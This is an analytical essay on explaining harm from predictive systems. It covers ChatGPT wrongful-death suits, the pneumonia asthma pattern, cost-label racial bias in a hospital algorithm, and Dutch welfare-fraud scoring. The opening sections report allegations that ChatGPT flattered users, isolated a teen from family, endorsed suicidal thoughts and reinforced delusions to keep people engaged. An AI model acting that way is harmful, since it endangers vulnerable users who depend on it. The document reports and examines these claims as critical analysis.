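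In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the suit was the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that when Adam told ChatGPT about his mental health problems, it systematically isolated him from the people close to him. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death, selling a defectively designed product and failing to warn about it.

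Adam died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. If sycophancy played a part, it came from an earlier version. Rolling back to a previous version in April therefore couldn't address the complaint of families like the Raines.

In its answer to the suit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had been at risk before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use. Even if true, these points don't rule out the parents' claim. A person who was already vulnerable might still have lived if a conversation had gone differently, in which case the death depended on both the vulnerability and the conversation.

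More families later sued OpenAI. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). By December 1, the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

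One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the update. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and neither ended them nor alerted anyone when he wrote about suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. No court has tested these claims. The organisation also filed suits for two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis from which they are now recovering.

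The two sides disagree about the cause. The families blame OpenAI's product decisions. They say the company designed ChatGPT to create emotional intimacy and keep people talking. In a complaint described by Tech Justice Law, they also say it rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, plaintiffs claim that people inside OpenAI warned before the release that the model was "dangerously sycophantic". If documents confirm that warning, they will be much better evidence about the release than anything in the model's weights.

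In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a case about a stalker, it told Bloomberg Government that it had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards help, and that it works with mental health clinicians (*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

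A central legal question in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI calls it a service, which would shield the company from product liability law. The answer affects which explanations matter in court. Under strict product liability, the families would have to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. To prove negligence, they would also have to show what the company knew or should have known, and that it failed to take reasonable care, so the history of training and release becomes central. Either way, they have to prove that the conversations made a difference to the person who died, which requires evidence about that person's life as well as about the chatbot.

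On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, four months after Florida sued. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. This is close to the theory Lambert rejected, and to prove it the states would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended.

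By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, and no trial date in the San Francisco cases had been reported. The rulings so far are preliminary. In April, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. He found that the related state cases would not resolve all of the suit's claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In an earlier case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle similar suits involving teenagers, AI Productivity reports, so those cases won't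 produce a ruling on what caused the harm.

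## Medical risk scores that depend on hospital practice

Doctors can read some medical models term by term, unlike the model that flattered ChatGPT's users, which outsiders can't examine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one that estimated how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in its data, but a hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home some of the patients in the most danger.

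*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that predicted patients' medical costs. Hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care, and Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The cost model and the model that predicted death were both good at predicting their labels, but those labels depended on how the health system had treated earlier patients.

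### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Hospitals would admit patients at high risk of death and treat the rest as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, while logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted facts about the patient, scored 0.77.

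Another system in the project learned rules that people could read. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account from inside the project, one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

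Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under this intensive treatment, and that 20% of them would die if the hospital sent them home. Among other patients, 11% die under ordinary care. An accurate model then puts the risk at 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for the others. If the hospital starts admitting only patients whose risk is above 8%, it sends the patients with asthma home, and deaths among them rise from 50 per thousand to 200. In symbols, the model estimates

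P(death | asthma, usual treatment) = 0.05

but the decision about admission depends on

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.20

The same model would not cause this harm in a hospital that used it only to forecast deaths under its current practice, or that admitted everyone with asthma regardless of their score. Switching to a different model trained on the same records would have helped less than changing how the hospital used the model, because logistic regression found the same pattern as the rule learner, and the researchers were sure that the neural networks had too.

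Nobody could have found the reason for the pattern by studying the weights. If asthma did protect people against pneumonia, the records could have looked the same, and training would have produced the same model. The doctors could tell the two explanations apart because they knew what hospitals did when patients with asthma arrived.

### A model that doctors can read

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on records from the project, covering 14,199 patients. It adds up separate terms:

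log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of factors

Each single-factor term is a graph showing how much one fact about the patient raises or lowers the estimate. The model had 56 terms in all and was slightly more accurate than the other methods the researchers tested, including some that are much harder to read. It also lowered its risk estimate for patients who had asthma.

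The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If the asthma term were −0.3 (an invented value), an otherwise average patient's estimated risk would fall to about 7.6%. A doctor can delete the term or change it so that asthma raises the risk, but the model doesn't show how large the increase should be. A term of +0.3 would put the risk at 13%, and +1 would put it at 23%. Doctors can't estimate the right value from the records if hospitals hardly ever sent such patients home, and they can't ethically withhold care to find out.

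The model had other suspicious terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the estimated risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also gave a lower estimate for patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. Doctors seem to skip this test for patients who look healthy, so a missing result is a good sign. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, a missing result would no longer mean that a doctor had found the patient healthy, but the model would still lower the estimate.

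In the original project, the researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to handle the asthma pattern, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

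This is a good argument for looking inside models. Someone with only the outputs could have found the asthma pattern by changing that one entry in a patient's record, but only if they had thought to try it. With a readable rule, people could see the pattern without suspecting it first. They still needed the doctors' knowledge of hospital practice to explain it. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading even a fully legible model as a description of causes, because their model accurately explains its own predictions but those predictions still rest on correlations.

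### Cost as a stand-in for need

A strange rule in the pneumonia model made people suspicious before any patient was at risk. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was already in wide use. Tools of this type score about 200 million Americans each year, according to industry estimates.

Health systems use such tools to find patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems try to pick the patients with the greatest need. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the score went to their own doctor, who decided whether the programme would help.

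The model's inputs came from a year of a patient's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines, procedures and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The manufacturer and the hospital then treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' bills and medical records. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

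As a prediction of cost, though, the score was about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. If R is the score,

E[cost | R, Black] ≈ E[cost | R, White]

E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, White]

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Overall, Black patients in the study had higher average costs than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. They had lower costs for planned care, such as specialist visits and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

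### Two equally ill patients

Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. The first sees specialists regularly and will cost $9,800 next year. The second finds it hard to get time off work for appointments and will cost $8,000. The programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000.

A perfectly accurate cost model selects the first patient but not the second. It can do this without data on race, because last year's claims show who saw specialists. If each further condition adds $1,800 to a patient's costs, the second patient needs a fifth condition to match the first patient's costs. More accurate cost prediction won't help her, since the model already predicts her costs exactly.

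An insurer could use the same two predictions to estimate next year's bills without misjudging either patient. Payers do use scores this way. *Risk Adjustment in Value-based Payment Models for Primary Care*, a position paper from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes scores that estimate the cost of caring for each patient so that payments to doctors can reflect it. The label matches the purpose here, but this use could still cause harm over time, because a clinic that receives less money for patients who have had too little care may go on giving them too little.

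The hospital's doctors knew their patients and decided on most enrolments, so they could have corrected the score, but they corrected it only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. If the doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores, the share would have been 26.9%. So a hospital that gave its doctors a forecast of illness alongside the score could have enrolled many more Black patients.

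### What changing the label did

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. Here, "active chronic conditions" are those that flared up during the year, and "avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

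| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme is meant to save money.

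The study's best-known figure, a larger rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers took the original model's highest-scoring group and replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These swaps relied on how ill the patients turned out to be, information no model has in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this rise to relabelling, but relabelling produced the smaller change in the table.

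The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own records. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A model with a different label would therefore have helped in the same hospital. Buying from a competitor probably would not have been enough. Actuaries reviewed the ten most widely used algorithms and judged all of them by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar algorithms.

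### Social structure or the choice of label

Smart and Kasirzadeh use this hospital algorithm as their main example. On their account, it discriminated because people designed and deployed it in a health system with long-standing racial inequities. Black patients had lower healthcare costs because of exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in their communities, so using cost as the label reproduced those inequities in the scores. They think an explanation centred on the model would probably have highlighted cost as an important input without exposing the racial bias.

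The model's internals would not have been enough to explain the harm. An analyst who studied them would have seen how past costs and treatments affected the score, and perhaps that some combination of inputs tracked race. She would not have learned that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because that requires data on patients' race and later health, neither of which was an input. The label, meaning the outcome the model was trained to predict, isn't in the weights either, but an analyst could infer it by checking which recorded outcome the scores matched best, or ask the manufacturer.

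An edit like the one Karvonen and Marks made to hiring models might even have backfired. Identical résumés should clearly be treated equally, but the Black patients in this study were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for the White patients. Removing everything in the data that tracks race could remove some of the evidence of that difference.

But noticing that a model relies on past costs can be more useful than Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost, changing only the inputs. One model used all 150 available inputs. The other left out past costs and demographics and used the remaining 128, which described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year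 and enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The data were synthetic records that Obermeyer's team released to imitate the real ones, so the size of the effect at a real hospital is less certain.

The smaller model did better because, among patients with the same current illnesses, past spending helps to predict future spending but may be only weakly related to future need, or even inversely related to it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show mathematically that an input can do harm when, with the other inputs held fixed, it is related to the label and to the true goal in opposite directions. An analyst can measure the relation to the label from the model's data. To determine the relation to the true goal, she needs some knowledge of hospitals, either data on the true goal or an assumption about how the label came about.

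The label is a strong alternative to social structure as an explanation for the disparity. The manufacturer's trial removed most of it without establishing why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues list many possible reasons for the lower costs, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. They also mention an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. They don't determine how much each reason contributes, but they conclude that "label biases are fixable".

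The seemingly neutral cost label put Black patients at a disadvantage because less was spent on their care than on the care of equally ill White patients. The repair doesn't close this spending gap, so a Black patient who doesn't get into the programme will still tend to receive less care than a White patient with the same illnesses.

Someone who picks a new label without understanding what was wrong with the old one may repeat the problem. For example, a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) says more generally that a stand-in for disease may instead measure access to care, and that diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources. Obermeyer and colleagues say that producing better labels takes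 deep understanding of the field.

The choice of label better explains why the programme passed over sick Black patients, because changing the label alone removed most of the disparity. To explain why the label disadvantaged Black patients rather than White ones, we need the spending gap and the social conditions behind it that Smart and Kasirzadeh describe. A developer could fix the score without a theory of structural racism, knowing only that the relationship between cost and illness differs by race. But that is a fact about patients and hospitals, which the developer has to learn from outside the model.

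Smart and Kasirzadeh call the use of cost "a fundamental misunderstanding of the relationship between costs and needs". Obermeyer and colleagues consider it reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) traces the bias to the choice between cutting costs and widening access to care. If a hospital mainly wanted to save money, cost was a label closer to its purpose than the word "need" suggests, and questions should go to the people who set that purpose.

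### Products and rules since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues didn't name the product. Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Obermeyer and colleagues had found the same, but they objected to using predicted cost to decide who needed care, which the reply didn't address. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

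The 84% improvement came from a trial, and in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still working towards a version for release. At least one large health system has since built a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital admissions instead of total cost. This label resembles the avoidable costs in the table, but it isn't neutral either. Patients who can't easily see a doctor may go to the emergency room more often, which would raise their scores instead of lowering them.

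*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule. In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that directly addresses such tools. The text in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (current in February 2026) bars covered health providers from discriminating through tools that support patient care decisions. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

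This duty to look for risky tools depends on a tool's inputs, but the 2019 algorithm's harm came from its label. The duty might have applied anyway, because the algorithm used age and sex. A version without those two inputs could have produced the same racial disparity without falling under the duty, though the general ban on discrimination would still have applied. A court has since struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) reports that those parts concern gender identity.

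Another change in 2026 matters more for algorithms that don't use race. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under Title VI, the civil rights law that bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, the test at issue in the Workday case, to determine discrimination under that law. An algorithm that excludes race and predicts cost equally well for everyone is difficult to challenge as intentional discrimination, so disparate impact, which is based on how groups fare, would have been the natural way to challenge it.

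The physician Yusuf Yeşil argues in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (2026) that looser federal certification of health software saves developers money but forces health systems to vet clinical AI themselves. Hospitals have the medical records needed to compare risk scores with patients' illnesses, but they may lack the staff to do it.

### Checking labels and language models

Researchers have developed ways to catch a bad label before a model goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a metric based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients a model marked as high-risk by total cost, the metric differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. A developer could compare several candidate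 labels this way and choose between them without first explaining the spending gap.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcomes better than one it shouldn't predict. An evaluator lists acceptable outcomes, such as several measures of illness, and one unacceptable outcome, such as race. The algorithm passes only if the evidence shows that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one. A failure is inconclusive because there may be too little data. In an admissions example, an algorithm passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but not when it was race.

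The test requires records of outcomes but no access to the model's internals. Coston argues that when an algorithm fails, its developers should reconsider what to predict, and perhaps whether to predict anything, whereas the usual fairness methods adjust the model without changing its target. The evaluator still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable, and someone who considered cost a fair measure of need would put it on the wrong list.

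*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) audits six families of language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, with the same kind of paired comparison as the hiring studies. The care-management algorithm would have passed such an audit, because changing a patient's race while keeping the claims the same would not have changed the score.

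## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the hospital algorithm through the scores it gave to patients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the actual model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to choose which people on welfare to investigate, and published its findings with WIRED in March 2023. Amsterdam later gave the newsroom several versions of a similar model, called Smart Check.

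Both cities wanted to find people who were receiving, or had applied for, welfare they weren't entitled to. This was a sensitive subject because the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

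### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its approximately 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud score, using a model it had developed with the consulting firm Accenture. Anyone in the top tenth was likely to face an investigation, and the city usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year.

Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes how the reporters got their material after filing more than a hundred public records requests in eight countries. Rotterdam released its source code and documentation but withheld the model file, which was needed to calculate scores. The city argued that fraudsters would use the file to game the system. The reporters replied that the most influential input was age, which nobody can change. Rotterdam handed over the file in autumn 2022, after a dispute of about a year that included an appeal hearing that September.

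Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The web page with the charts also contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it had included them by mistake. The records did not include the labels, so the reporters couldn't tell which of these people had broken the rules.

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is a woman, and outputs a number. The model had 500 trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and it turned their combined output into a score between 0 and 1. The score estimated the probability that a person had broken the rules, on purpose or by mistake.

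Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs. They included the length of a person's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports (Lighthouse Reports, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023). Other inputs recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance.

### Which traits raised the score

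The reporters first scored the real records and checked which groups were over-represented in the top tenth of scores. They then ran a paired test like the ones on résumés, scoring two copies of the records that differed only in everyone's gender. They repeated both comparisons for the other inputs. The table gives some of the results, where "flagged" means scoring in the top tenth.

| Comparison | Other characteristics | Result |
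|---|---|---|
| Youngest and oldest ages tested | Held fixed | Average score of 0.559 against 0.45 |
| Poor and strong Dutch | Held fixed | Flagged 2.22 times as often |
| Women and men | Held fixed | Flagged 1.25 times as often |
| Parents of one child and the expected 10% | Held fixed | Flagged 1.09 times as often |
| Parents and their share of the records | As recorded | Flagged almost 1.7 times as often |
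| People with and without financial problems | As recorded | Flagged more than twice as often |

The two results for parents differ because having a child had only a small effect in itself. Most of the gap came from other traits common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. Women, by contrast, scored only 0.01 higher than men on average in the real records but almost 0.02 higher when only gender differed, so their other traits must have partly offset the effect of gender.

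Traits could also combine to raise a person's score. When the reporters gave everyone in the records the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of them, over five times as many as when everyone was scored as a single Dutch man.

Lighthouse Reports describes this as taking the model apart from the inside, which is true of the list of inputs and the code. The experiments, however, only required running the model on altered records. Anyone with unlimited access to the scores could have run them without seeing the model's decision trees. The model file mattered mainly because the city offered no other way to get scores.

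In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that the city could have foreseen the bias from the list of inputs alone. They published the relative importance of some of these inputs, on a scale where age scores 100. A mother's age when she first gave birth scored 11.17, the number of children 10.85 and being a woman 9.90. The city removed the input for being a woman in 2021 but kept the other two. In their view, the model continued an older practice in which Dutch officials judged mothers, especially migrant mothers, by how far their families departed from a married couple with a male breadwinner.

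The list should have prompted someone to test the model, but it couldn't have replaced the test. An importance score measures how much a model relies on an input, not whether the input raises or lowers the result. Turkish speakers, for example, were under-represented among people with high scores, though one might have guessed that the model would flag them unusually often. The history may well explain why the city recorded so much about people's families, but it could affect the scores only through the inputs and the training cases, as the screening-off argument implies.

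### What the model file left out

Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If the city investigated 100 people, it would find about 21 rule-breakers by choosing at random and about 32 by using the model. The number of people investigated needlessly would fall from about 79 to 68. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the gain is small for a system that uses 315 facts about each person.

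Without the labels, the reporters couldn't check whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men. They also couldn't rule out that some of the groups it flagged did break the rules more often.

The training data was also a poor sample of people on welfare. About half of the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important input, and the model gave young people the highest scores.

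The model file did not show how the city had chosen these cases. Some came from random checks, others from anonymous tips or from themed investigations, such as one into all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports points out that this mixture can bias a model even if no caseworker is prejudiced. Suppose that 20% of women and 20% of men break the rules, but that 40% of the people named in tips do. The city investigates 100 women, 80 after tips and 20 at random, and finds 32 + 4 = 36 rule-breakers. It also investigates 100 men, 20 after tips and 80 at random, and finds 8 + 16 = 24. A model trained on these records would rate women as one and a half times as likely as men to break the rules.

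The model also contains no record of what happened to people after they were flagged. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly sorting through laundry and counting toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits. Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, went through repeated investigations that damaged her health, although they showed that she had done nothing wrong.

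Rotterdam said it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. That aim could also be a reason to help people with their forms, as the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten argued to the city council in April 2021. They wrote that risk profiling in social security mostly finds mistakes rather than fraud, and that the city was putting people who read poorly on a list of suspects when it could have helped them with the paperwork (FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, 2021).

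The Dutch report on the case, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), was written by a committee of two academics, two people from ombudsmen's offices and an alderman from another city. They judged that low literacy was a reasonable way to pick out people who might need help, but not people to put through a stressful check. So the same scores could have done far less harm in an office that, like one of the two landlords, responded to a high score by offering help.

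It is hard to establish why Rotterdam chose checks, even from the city's own files. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's court of audit, found that nobody could trace which ethical choices officials had made about the algorithm. The code included a test for groups that were over-represented among high scorers, but the city told the reporters it had never used the test. Other internal tests found bias. Rotterdam changed the inputs four times but failed to remove the bias, and it put the model on hold in 2021, well before the reporters published.

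### How investigations feed back into the data

Rotterdam retrained its model every year on new data that included the people the model had selected for investigation, so each version's selections affected the next version.

In a hypothetical city, two groups of equal size have the same fraud rate, 5%. The city investigates 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, and finds 3 cases in A and 2 in B. It then divides the next 100 investigations in proportion to the cases found, so group A gets 60 again, and the split stays the same in every later round. After ten rounds, the records show 30 cases in A and 20 in B, which looks like solid evidence of a difference in fraud rates that doesn't exist.

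If the city instead investigates only the group where it found more cases, the split becomes 100 to 0 in the second round. The city then finds no new cases in group B and gets no new evidence that B's rate is the same as A's.

This result comes from research on predictive policing, software that tells police where to patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagine an officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in the first area and a black ball for each one in the second. The officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if he discovers a crime there.

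If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(r, b), where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. For 3 red and 2 black, that distribution has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The 60 to 40 split in the example is therefore only the average. Chance in the early draws could instead make the split settle at 80 to 20, or 40 to 60.

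If the crime rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually goes almost only to the area with the higher rate. With rates of 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the second area approaches 100%. Reports from residents weaken this effect because they don't depend on where the officer goes, but Ensign and colleagues show that they don't remove it.

Their remedy is to discard some of the finds from the area that gets more visits. In the welfare example, the city would keep each find with a probability equal to the other group's share of investigations. That leaves an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 cases in group A and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in group B, so the next round is split evenly. This corrects the data before the model receives it, so the model doesn't have to change.

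Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier simulated crime-prediction software on drug crime in Oakland, California. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, police would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. Lum said there was nothing wrong with the algorithm, which had learned the patterns in its data.

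It isn't clear how far this applies to Rotterdam. The city investigated the people at the top of a ranking, which is closer to the 100-to-0 rule than to the proportional one. But its model learned from individual people, each labelled as having broken the rules or not, rather than from a count of cases. Investigating a group more often adds innocent people to the data as well as rule-breakers, and 3 in 60 is the same rate as 2 in 40, so the simple loop would not raise that group's scores by itself. Tips, themed checks and the near absence of young people from the data seem more likely sources of error. Nobody appears to have measured how much the model's selections changed its later versions.

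El Aazani and colleagues recommend continual random checks as a safeguard, since these measure how often each group breaks the rules without relying on the model's predictions. Rotterdam carried out random checks but mixed the results with the other cases in the training data.

### Smart Check, a model people could read

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. The model would screen new applications, a job that caseworkers did at the time, instead of ranking everyone on welfare. The city hoped that it would send fewer people for investigation and find a larger share of real problems.

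Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check, a model from the same family as the readable pneumonia model. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

Employees reviewed a flagged application before it could be rejected. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, one employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, in another department, made the decision.

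The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so it was an imperfect measure of wrongdoing, as cost was of illness in the hospital case.

Amsterdam then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

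The model's 15 inputs did not include nationality or gender, and nobody could have seen these gaps by reading the model's terms. The gaps depended on how assets, addresses and earlier benefits varied between groups, and on which applicants staff later cleared.

Whether the model was unfair, and to whom, also depended on the measure. These are the figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
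|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

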